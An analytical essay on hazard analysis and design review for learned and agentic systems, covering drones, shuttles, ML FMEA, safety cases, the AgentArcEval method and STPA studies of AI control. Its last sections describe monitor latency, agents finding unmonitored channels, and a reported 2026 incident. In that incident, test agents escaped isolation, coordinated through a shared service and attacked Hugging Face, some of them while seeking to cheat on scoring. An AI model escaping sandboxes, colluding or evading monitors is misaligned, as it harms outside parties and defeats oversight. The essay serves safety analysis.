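Senczyszyn and colleagues tried the method on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest and must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles. They divided its mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and report results for obstacle avoidance. Using the four STPA questions, they identified four unsafe actions: the drone does not avoid an obstacle, swerves when there is none, reacts too late, or reacts too weakly. An analyst could have listed these actions without a drone. The tests then measured how often the drone got past a single tree.

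| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. Most failures came from reactions of the wrong strength, and in 9 m/s wind some were too weak and others too strong. The team could not have predicted from the list of unsafe actions which of the four would cause the most failures, or at what wind speed.

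The results of Senczyszyn and colleagues do not support their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s. Even without wind, the drone came closer than 0.25 m to the tree. Coming that close is the first hazard on their list, but they counted those flights as successes. The samples are also small. The flight paths they show come from 20 flights per condition. If the 95% success rate also rests on 20 flights, one of them failed, and the true failure rate could be above one in five at the usual 95% confidence level. Even 20 successes in 20 flights would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%.

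In response, they introduced wind into the training in stages and added a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They leave the results to a later paper, so the case does not yet show that a round of RL-STPA makes a network safer.

The choice of subtasks also limits which hazards analysts can find. Senczyszyn and colleagues derived theirs from successful flights, so their list would omit any phase that occurs only after something has gone wrong, such as recovering after clipping a branch.

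For the shuttle, the phases might be driving, approaching a person, stopping, waiting and moving off. A team can write this list before training, and "waiting" leads to the crouching pedestrian about as directly as the brake-release command did in design A. The team could still fail to test for this hazard. If the test of moving off begins with a stationary shuttle and an empty image, it leaves out the seconds in which she dropped out of view, and the network correctly drives away. Someone has to decide to start the test earlier and to include "a person disappears below the camera" among the disturbances. Six disturbances at five strengths each already produce 15,625 combinations, or 312,500 simulated crossings at 20 runs per combination, so teams have a strong incentive to keep the list of disturbances short.

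### Steps of the training process

Car manufacturers use process FMEA, in which analysts examine each step of making a part instead of the part itself. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to making a learned component. The method suits design B because its training has distinct steps, even though its network has no distinct parts.

Schmitt and colleagues use eleven steps: collect data requests; collect, ingest, validate and preprocess the data; train, tune, analyse, deploy and validate the model; and analyse feedback from use. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help the team think of ways each step could go wrong. The team multiplies the usual FMEA ratings for severity, occurrence and detection to get a risk priority number. A high detection rating means the problem is hard to notice. Schmitt and colleagues also supply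 a template filled with common failures and the usual remedies.

Here is an invented row for design B, with ratings from 1 to 10.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Collect data requests |
| Guide word | Too little |
| Failure | The request does not ask for enough pedestrians after dark |
| Cause | The team writes it in June and specifies only a total number of images |
| Effect | The shuttle brakes late, or not at all, for people at night |
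| Severity × occurrence × detection | 10 × 6 × 7 = 420 |
| Action | Set separate minimums for day, dusk and night, and count before training |
| Expected ratings afterwards | 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 |

The action depends on what the team counts. Suppose it collects 200,000 images with a pedestrian in them, and 2% are from after dark. At ten images a second, with each person in view for five seconds, those 4,000 night-time images show only 80 people. If one person in 40 carries an umbrella, only two of the 80 will have one. The minimums should therefore be numbers of different people, and the team can correct the request before anyone drives the route.

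A less serious problem, such as a late software release rated 2 × 5 × 4, also scores 40. A team that sorts its rows by the final number alone would rank the release and the night-time pedestrian equally, so it should look at the severity column first.

Some remedies in the template are weaker than the one above. For badly chosen input features, Schmitt and colleagues recommend recording every transformation of the data, which helps engineers trace a mistake but does not prevent it. In 2025 they had no applied case and said one was still needed.

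A careful team could complete all eleven steps and still train a network to do the wrong thing, because none of the steps begins with the hazards of the whole vehicle. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds a "Step Zero" for defining the problem and analysing system-level hazards, and a step for constructing the ground truth (the answers a network learns from) or the reward. It illustrates these additions with an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot, and supplies its own rating criteria because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning.

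The ground-truth step is especially useful for an end-to-end system. If design B learns by copying a human driver, its ground truth is whatever the driver did with the steering and brakes. But the driver sees things the camera does not. When a pedestrian crouches in front of the bumper, the driver leans forward, sees her and waits. The recording shows an empty road and a car that stays still, while other recordings show an empty road and a car that pulls away. An analyst who asks "how could the ground truth be wrong?" can find this conflict without a trained network.

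The method helps less with hazards that do not come from training. No part of the pipeline covers the panel in front of both sensors or whether the radar can override the network, so a team would have to raise those issues in Step Zero.

### Claims in a safety argument

Whoever approves an end-to-end vehicle will want an argument that it is safe, and that argument can be divided into parts even if the network has no modules. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) divides it using Assurance 2.0, a style of safety case that adds "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, to the usual claims, arguments and evidence.

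The top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Chen and colleagues replace it with the claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements, supported by a side claim that those requirements are complete and correct. They then divide the argument three times:

1. By phase: requirements, testing, and the period after deployment.
2. By stage within each phase, following international standards. This gives five stages for requirements, six for testing and four for deployment.
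3. By factor within each stage: the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation involved. "Materials" here includes data sets and documents. Each factor has a second claim about how someone checked its quality.

Fifteen stages with ten claims each make at least 150 subcases before anyone adds a defeater. Chen and colleagues keep the subcases in 15 spreadsheets and are planning software to draw the diagrams.

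The paper applies the framework to AV2.0, an end-to-end driving system from Wayve, where one of its authors works. It works through three of the 15 spreadsheets: the materials for the requirements phase, the people for testing, and the methods for use after deployment. For a test manager, the evidence is a CV and a report confirming suitable qualifications and experience. For the data set, it includes a score for how well the data suits the vehicle's operating conditions. In the row on running the tests, the claim about staff refers to setting up the test environment, apparently because of a copying error, which is easy to miss among 150 subcases.

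None of the three spreadsheets identifies a way the vehicle could hit someone. STPA appears only among the methods for investigating incidents after deployment. The division covers the organisation that builds the car thoroughly but does not break down what the car does. Chen and colleagues also say that their current quality measures are qualitative and therefore insufficient for complex evidence.

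For shuttle design B, all 150 subcases could have good evidence even if nobody had thought of the crouching pedestrian. That omission would undermine only the side claim that the requirements are complete, so the whole argument depends on how hard someone tries to defeat that claim.

Guide words can help there too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes exercises for checking whether a person who approves an AI system understands it. In one, the person has 90 minutes to find unrecorded defeaters without automated help, using the words "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if". On the shuttle, "assumed" might prompt someone to ask who checked that the network receives earlier images. "Wrong level" might lead them to a claim about stopping distance that rests on a test of single images, and "deferred"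 to the undecided question of whether the radar can override the network.

In another exercise, a person looks for two or three substantive errors planted in a plausible analysis, without being told how many there are. A shuttle team could use it to test its reviewers. If the reviewers find only one of three planted errors, the team has reason to doubt that they found most of the real ones, although three errors are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

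### Recovering structure from a trained network

A team could instead train design B and then look for modules inside it. HILLS and DeepSTPA treat layers, or blocks of several layers, as the parts. Layers are stable, because the designers fix them before training, and complete, because everything the network computes passes through them. But a layer usually has no job that an analyst could describe in terms of the road, so a failure such as "layer 12 passes on too little" does not lead to a question about a pedestrian.

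Patterns of activity inside the network might be more meaningful. Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest grouping the situations in which a network shows similar internal activity, as one way to find subtasks. One group might contain all the moments when the shuttle waits for someone. In the drone study they used the phases of the flight instead, and they leave automatic discovery of subtasks to future work. Even if it succeeds, it will divide situations rather than the network, so analysts still would not learn which part of the network does what.

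Interpretability researchers study how networks arrive at their outputs. To find a network's working parts, they look for internal units that respond to something recognisable, then switch them off to see what changes. Suppose the shuttle's team finds a group of units that becomes active whenever a pedestrian is in view. The shuttle normally brakes for 99 of 100 staged pedestrians, but with the group switched off it brakes for only 5. The team could now draw a box labelled "notices pedestrians", but a hazard analysis needs more from that box than a plausible label.

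The analysis depends on the box staying the same when the network is retrained. Salay and colleagues expected that any functional parts inside a network could change arbitrarily with slightly different training data. The team can test this by training the network five times and repeating the search each time. The units may be in different places, which does not matter provided a group with the same role exists. But if three of the networks have one group for all pedestrians and two have separate groups for people walking and people standing still, an analysis of the first network does not apply to the others. The team would have to repeat the analysis after every retraining, whereas an analysis of design A's diagram remains valid with a new detector.

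The set of boxes also has to be complete. In the example, the shuttle still braked for 5 pedestrians with the group switched off, so some other route through the network can apply the brakes, and nobody knows what else that route responds to. The shuttle's quality scenario allows one failure in 50,000 encounters. A diagram that correctly predicted the network's behaviour in 99% of encounters would be a remarkable result for interpretability research, but it would be wrong about 500 of those 50,000. The dangerous encounters may well be among the 500, because rare situations contribute least to an average.

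Senczyszyn and colleagues describe a similar limit. They can find correlations between conditions and failures, but write that true causal understanding of a network's decisions remains limited. A recovered diagram is therefore a reasonable source of questions, but the team shouldn't rely on it to rule out hazards. If the team searches for units that keep track of a person who has just left the image, it has to test that case whether or not it finds any, and it should do so at once if it finds none.

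### Which analyses come early enough

A recovered diagram cannot help a team choose between designs A and B, because the team can recover it only after building and training design B. Each of the other analyses has a part that a team could complete before then, although Senczyszyn and colleagues start theirs from a trained network.

| Analysis | Possible before training | Needs a trained network |
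|---|---|---|
| HILLS and DeepSTPA | System and development levels, sizes of layers | Finding which layer contributed to a wrong output |
| RL-STPA | Hazards, phases of the mission, unsafe actions | Disturbance tests, limits on operation |
| ML FMEA | Data requests, labels or reward, plans for later steps | Error analysis, feedback from use |
| Assurance 2.0 | Claims, requirements, known defeaters | Test results, operating records |
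| Recovered modules | Nothing | Everything |

The drone example gives a rough idea of how much extra training can follow when a hazard is found late. The drone was first trained for 20 million steps. After tests showed that it performed poorly in wind, Senczyszyn and colleagues added 3 million steps for each wind level. If that means the four levels above zero, the correction added 12 million steps, or 60% of the original training. An ML FMEA row on what weather the simulator should include would have identified wind as a concern before training began, though not the wind speed at which the drone would begin to fail.

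## What can be evaluated in systems built on general-purpose models?

A team can check its data requests before training only if it does the training itself. Most teams that build agents instead take a general-purpose model that another company has already trained, such as a large language model, and connect it to their own tools. They can't correct the model's training data, but they design the rest of the system, so reviewers have more to examine than in shuttle design B.

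### Structure around the model and inside it

The language model that acts as the campus's remote operator in an earlier example is one such agent. When a shuttle stops and does not start moving again, the model receives a message and works out what to do.

```
message: "Shuttle 2 has stopped"
               |
               v
memory --> language model --> guardrail --> tools
               ^                              |
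               +---------- results -----------+

tools: camera feeds, maintenance records, messages to staff, brake release
```

The memory holds notes from earlier incidents. The guardrail blocks forbidden requests before they reach a tool. Each tool's permissions determine, for example, whether the agent can only read the maintenance records or also add to them. Engineers specified all of this, but they specified almost nothing about how the model does the task internally, and no identifiable part of the model is dedicated to deciding whether the road is clear.

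The agent may also put together a new workflow for each request. For one incident, it might open the front camera, find an empty road and release the brakes. For another, it might look up the maintenance records, find a report of a faulty bumper sensor and message staff. With four tools and up to five calls per incident, there are 1,364 possible sequences, too many for reviewers to trace a scenario through them all, and that count ignores differences in what the agent writes in each call.

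They can still rule out some hazards for every sequence at once. If the brake release works only while the bumper sensor detects nothing, the agent can't drive the shuttle into a person the sensor has detected, whatever the agent does first. This protection is outside the model, so it also still works if the model is replaced.

Shared resources are harder to judge. Suppose three shuttles each have an agent that can add to the same maintenance records. After a wet week, one agent writes that the bumper sensor gives false alarms in the rain. A month later, another agent finds the note and treats a real detection as a false alarm. A diagram of one shuttle's agent does not show this route between agents, because the route runs through the maintenance records, which the engineers think of as storage.

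### An adaptation of ATAM for agents

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentArcEval*, adapt ATAM to systems like this. Rick Kazman, who helped to develop ATAM, is one of them. They searched for papers on architecture evaluation, found 1,080 and selected 119 that presented a method, a tool or a case study. They asked whether the existing methods could be applied to agents, and whether they supported autonomy, continuous change and general scenarios, which are templates from which a team writes its own. They concluded that the methods were unsuitable for agents as they stood. The paper does not report how many of the 119 fell short on each question, so the case rests mainly on the differences it describes between agents and other software:

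| Difference | Consequence for reviewers |
|---|---|
| Users state a broad goal, and the agent works out the tasks and the workflow as it runs | There is no single fixed structure to trace |
| The agent makes some tradeoffs itself, for example between cost and convenience | Architects set the limits, such as a spending cap or a fallback |
| The agent can change its memory, workflows and choice of tools over time | A finding may stop being true after the review |
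| Memory, planning, tools and other agents affect one another | Scenarios based only on users' concerns miss these interactions |

Lu and colleagues infer that guardrails become the main way architects control the system. That fits the shuttle, where one condition on the brake release covers all 1,364 sequences. Lu and colleagues also want evaluators to focus less on predefined requirements and more on whether the agent adapts well and whether people can see what it is doing. This goes too far for safety. The shuttle must not move towards a person in front of it, however the agent divides up its task, and the team can write that requirement before choosing a model.

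The evaluation starts much as it does in ATAM. The evaluators establish the agent's goals, review the laws and standards that apply to it, set requirements for its qualities and guardrails, and go through the architecture with the project team. Then, at design time, they write scenarios specific to the agent's circumstances, rank them and analyse the architecture. Unlike ATAM, the method includes recommending improvements.

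In the runtime steps, which have no counterpart in ATAM, the team monitors the agent for new risks, updates and reranks the scenarios, and repeats the analysis. On the campus, a fifth tool or a new version of the model would be a good reason to do this. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating and adapting an architecture after deployment is expensive.

### Eleven general scenarios

Lu and colleagues' catalogue contains one general scenario for each of eleven attributes: accuracy, adaptability, efficiency, privacy, security, fairness, availability, observability, transparency, safety and contestability (whether people can challenge a result). They included a situation only if it had occurred with a deployed agent and they could write it in the six-part format of a quality scenario. The first condition keeps the catalogue realistic but excludes hazards that no deployed agent has yet produced.

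The safety scenario reads as follows, reworded but with every part included.

| Part | General safety scenario |
|---|---|
| Source | A user, an external system or an internal monitor that detects potentially unsafe behaviour |
| Stimulus | Something happens that could lead the agent to do harm or to act in ways nobody intended |
| Environment | One in which safety is critical |
| Artifact | The prompt optimiser (which improves the instructions sent to the model) and the execution of the workflow |
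| Response | The agent detects the threat and triggers predefined safety mechanisms: refusing unsafe goals, halting operations, switching to a safe fallback, isolating faulty components, alerting people or activating guardrails |
| Response measure | The rate of threat detection, the percentage of unsafe events avoided, the percentage that need human intervention, and the time taken to mitigate a threat |

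The artifact is useful as a template because a team has to fill in what "unsafe" means for its own agent. But it leaves out the memory and any services that several agents share, so copying it would not lead a team to the note in the maintenance records. The response also depends on the agent detecting that it is unsafe, which an agent misled by that note would not do.

The measures need care as well. If ten misleading notes reach the agent and the campus knows only about the four that the agent reported, its records show four threats and four detections. The detection rate appears to be 100% when it is really 40%. The team can avoid this by staging the threats itself, so that it knows how many there were:

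| Part | Safety scenario for the shuttle's agent |
|---|---|
| Source | another shuttle's agent |
| Stimulus | its note in the maintenance records blames rain for false alarms from the bumper sensor |
| Environment | rain, with the shuttle stopped and a person lying in front of it, out of the camera's view |
| Artifact | the agent, its memory, the shared records, the guardrail and the brake release |
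| Response | the shuttle stays still, and a human operator receives an alert |
| Response measure | it never moves in 300 staged trials, and the alert arrives within 10 seconds in 95 cases out of 100 |

Reviewers can verify the first half of the response on paper if the brake release depends on the sensor and the sensor works. The alert depends on the model's behavior, so the team has to test it.

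### A tax assistant

Lu and colleagues tried their method on Luna, an agent that gives Australian tax professionals recommendations with references to the law. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They worked with the project's architects, developers and product managers to choose the most important attributes, and wrote one scenario for each.

| Attribute | State of the design before the review | Addition or change |
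|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The database stored each web page about a tax ruling as one item, which blurred the search results | Split the pages by question, rerank the search results with a language model, and keep a profile of each user |
| Adaptability | No support | A memory for users' feedback |
| Efficiency | No support | Look for an earlier answer to a similar question before writing a new one |
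| Transparency | Answers included reasons and references | List all the legal sources used, and the version of the model |
| Observability | No support | A layer that logs the inputs and outputs of every component |
| Contestability | Users could score and criticise answers | Record how each dispute is resolved |
| Privacy | Luna removed private details only from users' prompts | Guardrails on all components |

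The evaluation also recorded several tradeoffs. The team accepted that reranking costs more and takes longer in exchange for more relevant results. It decided against sending the model several versions of each question because the extra queries would cost too much. A graph of how questions and rules relate might represent the law better, but it would be expensive to update, so the team kept a database that finds text by similarity of meaning. Luna collects new rulings weekly instead of daily to save money, so its answers can miss up to a week of rulings.

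This is reasonable evidence that a structured review helps a team find missing components in an agent, since three of the seven attributes had no support before the review. But the seven did not include safety, security, fairness or availability. Bad tax advice seldom injures anyone, but it can lead to a fine, which is also a loss. The accuracy scenario partly covers this risk by requiring 95% of answers to be relevant, but a slightly unhelpful answer and a ruinous one count the same.

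A hazard analysis might also have examined how two of the additions interact. If a user wrongly "corrects" an answer about capital gains tax and the memory stores the correction, the next user with a similar question may receive the wrong answer in under a second, because Luna reuses earlier answers to save time. Luna checks reused answers against the latest law, but this check may catch changes in the law more reliably than misreadings of it. The adaptability scenario measures how often valid feedback leads to a correct update but has no measure for invalid feedback. Both components could therefore meet their scenarios while spreading the error from one client to another.

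Lu and colleagues did not evaluate Luna with another method for comparison or check their findings against later incidents. Two of them work for the company behind Luna. They also do not report carrying out the runtime steps, the largest departure from ATAM. They were applying the method to other agents and planned to publish comparative results.

### Who can stop the agent?

Analysts can also use STPA to examine an agent without inspecting the model's internals. They treat the model as one of several controllers and study the commands that pass between the model, other software and people.

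*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to an imaginary AI company that uses its own agent to help with research. The agent can read and write code and open web pages, and the company does not know whether the agent can be trusted. The loss to be prevented is the theft of the company's intellectual property. A weaker but trusted model and a second copy of the agent check the agent's work for signs of trouble, a human auditor inspects suspicious cases, and an internal security team can shut the deployment down.

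In one unsafe control action, the team shuts down the deployment too late after the agent has tried to send out secret code. Mylius gives a scenario that leads to this. The team has detected the attempt, but managers want to finish an important project. The team believes closer monitoring will be enough and lacks the authority to insist on a shutdown, so the agent keeps running and the code leaves the company. Testing the model alone would not find these causes, because they lie in the organisation.

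Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, followed the same late command to different causes. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt an AI's changes to a company's systems in time to prevent serious harm. They reconstructed a typical AI developer from public documents and drew three controllers above the company's code:

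| Controller | Commands |
|---|---|
| Safety and security staff | Shut down the agent, or replace its output with that of a trusted model |
| Software engineer | Instruct the agent, change its permissions or shut it down |
| Coding agent | Write code and run commands on the company's computers |

The safety staff might shut the agent down too late because their decision procedure is slow, or because the warning is waiting in a queue. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's published figure of a 30-minute delay before its monitors review an internal coding agent's work. An agent that acts every ten seconds completes 180 actions in that time. By then, even an instant shutdown may achieve little, because other automated systems may already have picked up the harmful code.

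They derive the constraint that the company must be able to detect and stop a dangerous action faster than the agent can complete it. If it can't, it has to slow the agent down or hold back its output, and either one delays the work. For example, if a one-hour task consists of 360 actions and the company holds one in 50 for a 30-minute review, about seven holds add three and a half hours. The share of actions to hold is therefore a tradeoff point between safety and speed, and an ATAM team could find it in the same diagram.

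Both papers show that analysts can derive specific questions about an agent from its surroundings, but neither analysed a real company from the inside, so they don't show that the answers would have prevented harm. Mylius cites better evidence from ordinary software. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding these early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

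### What the analysts left out

Mylius examined only deployment, not the tests that precede it, and placed the internet outside the system. He notes that a real analysis would have to add protections he did not model, such as sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated virtual computer).

Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their hazards because they had too little information to estimate how likely or severe each one was. A language model drafted about 250 causes of unsafe commands, and another instance of the model grouped them into 35 types. The researchers warn that using the model this way may have skewed the selection and does not guarantee full coverage.

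They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which analysts ask how ordinary variation in several activities could combine to cause harm, and found dangers that their STPA had missed. For instance, over several months, engineers grant a few exceptions to the agent's permissions, analysts delete warning rules that have never caught anything, and code reviewers get more work without more time. Each change is sensible, but together they weaken every safeguard. A change of model can have the same effect overnight, because the monitors are still tuned to the old one. The shuttle had this problem when engineers retrained its detector but kept a planner that compensated for the old detector's errors.

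FRAM's users assume that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so the method fits poorly if an agent adapts its behaviour to evade the controls.

STPA's four questions apply to the commands in the diagram. Carlucci and colleagues drew a single coding agent, so the diagram has no links between agents to examine. Their written description of the company covers such links. In it, they assume that agents can communicate only through monitored text, and they note that developers already recognised the danger of models discovering unmonitored channels.

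### When agents under test reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The research organisation METR carried out a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

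The incident allows a rough retrospective test of design reviews, because OpenAI has described several of the assumptions behind its test environment.

| Assumption | What the investigations found | Question for a design review |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with separate tasks cannot communicate | They shared a service for installing software, which METR understands its makers did not explicitly design to keep users apart | Can one agent leave anything there that another can read? |
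| The agents cannot reach the internet | The shared service could reach it | What can each service reach that the agent cannot? |
| Monitors will catch forbidden behaviour | OpenAI's monitors of agents' written reasoning did not run on these tests | Which monitors cover this test? |
| A warning will reach someone who can act on it | One team saw forbidden communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know its significance | Who receives the warning, and who can stop the test? |

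A reviewer could have asked all four questions without a trained model. The first two require only a diagram that includes the shared service. They resemble the question about the muddy panel in front of the shuttle's camera and radar. The other two concern people and monitoring, which an STPA control structure includes.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined security flaws in the shared service that nobody had known about, so the reviewer could not have predicted them. She could still have asked what would happen if someone took over that service, whatever the flaw. OpenAI has since added controls meant to prevent one compromised workload or service from giving access by itself to the internet or other internal networks. An architect can decide to add such controls before anyone finds a flaw.

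She could also have questioned how much depended on isolation. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to learn what the models could do. The level of safeguards is a tradeoff point because adding more makes the test safer but may hide some of a model's abilities. A team that removes one protection for this reason needs more confidence in those that remain.

### What only the trained models revealed

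OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. A reviewer might have marked these safeguards as a sensitivity point at design time, but she could not have determined from a diagram whether the factor would be 2 or 100.

The agents' persistence was also hard to predict. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board during the incident. METR says many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

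Reviewers could have asked in advance what an agent should do with an impossible task. They could also have proposed a cap on its computing, which Lu and colleagues list among the guardrails that architects should set. According to OpenAI, agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning were the main drivers of the incident. A tighter cap might have stopped them sooner, but it would also have shown less of what the models could do. Choosing the cap well would have required trials with the model.

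Some behaviour depended on a mistake that no reviewer was likely to foresee. Most of the agents already had the answer that would have earned them a passing score, but they continued because their reasoning relied on the false assumption that the scoring program also checked how they had obtained it. The two investigations emphasise different motives. OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver, while METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked. Isolating the agents properly would have addressed the danger in either case, but a team that wants to train the behaviour out of the model needs to know which account is right.

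OpenAI also found that forbidden communication became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the model most responsible for the incident. It believes the behavior came from training in which agents were allowed to work together. During the incident, one agent hesitated to act against an outside company, then went ahead after another agent approved. Others refused to take part. An analyst could have listed "an agent accepts an instruction from another agent" as a possible cause of harm, but only tests could show how often it happened.

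Such tests can be run before an accident. The first signs appeared in training in May, about two months before the attack. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because investigators had used what they knew about the incident to improve their monitoring, and OpenAI does not make clear whether the monitor used for the estimate includes those improvements.

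### Allowing for hindsight

The four questions in the table look obvious now that the answers are known, but before July they would have been part of a much longer list. If a company's agents share 25 services and reviewers ask three questions about each, most of the 75 answers will be harmless, and a busy team may stop before it reaches the one that matters. Reviewers might also have accepted a reassuring answer. OpenAI's technical report, published after the incident, still describes the environment for these tests as secure.

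Work from before the incident provides some evidence that these questions could have been asked then. In 2025, Mylius asked how an agent's access to file storage could become dangerous. One answer was that the agent could leave itself notes there to get around the regular clearing of its memory. He traced this partly to designers assuming that an agent would use the files only for its task. OpenAI's shared service involved much the same assumption, although Mylius imagined one agent writing to its later self, not hundreds writing to one another.

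Carlucci and colleagues came closer in June 2026. They cite a risk report from April in which Anthropic concedes that "models will discover unmonitored channels", and an Anthropic system card that records cases of a model getting around its restrictions, including those on internet access. The general hazard was therefore public knowledge three months before the attack. Nobody had publicly connected it to this service, and outsiders could not have done so without OpenAI's diagrams.

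Their work also gives a reason not to trust such an analysis too far. They considered whether secrets could leave a company through the side effects of an agent's normal work, and discarded this hazard as unrealistic given the controls they had assumed. The July incident shows that when a team dismisses a hazard because of its controls, its confidence should depend on how well it has verified those controls. The incident does not prove their judgment wrong, because it took place in a different setting.

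OpenAI had even stronger evidence internally. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A design review in June that included the team from late May could have started from an observed event instead of a guess. This supports the runtime steps in *AgentArcEval*, in which new observations lead to new scenarios, provided that the people who make the observations attend the review.

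One incident is too little evidence to judge a method by, and reviewers who know its outcome can hardly use it to test themselves fairly. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and that, according to METR, Anthropic has reported similar escapes from sandboxes. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate how training and deployment led to the most serious ones. If companies also recorded each system's design as it stood before the incident, including every service the agents shared, researchers could use these cases for blind tests like the one suggested earlier with the Mars Polar Lander.
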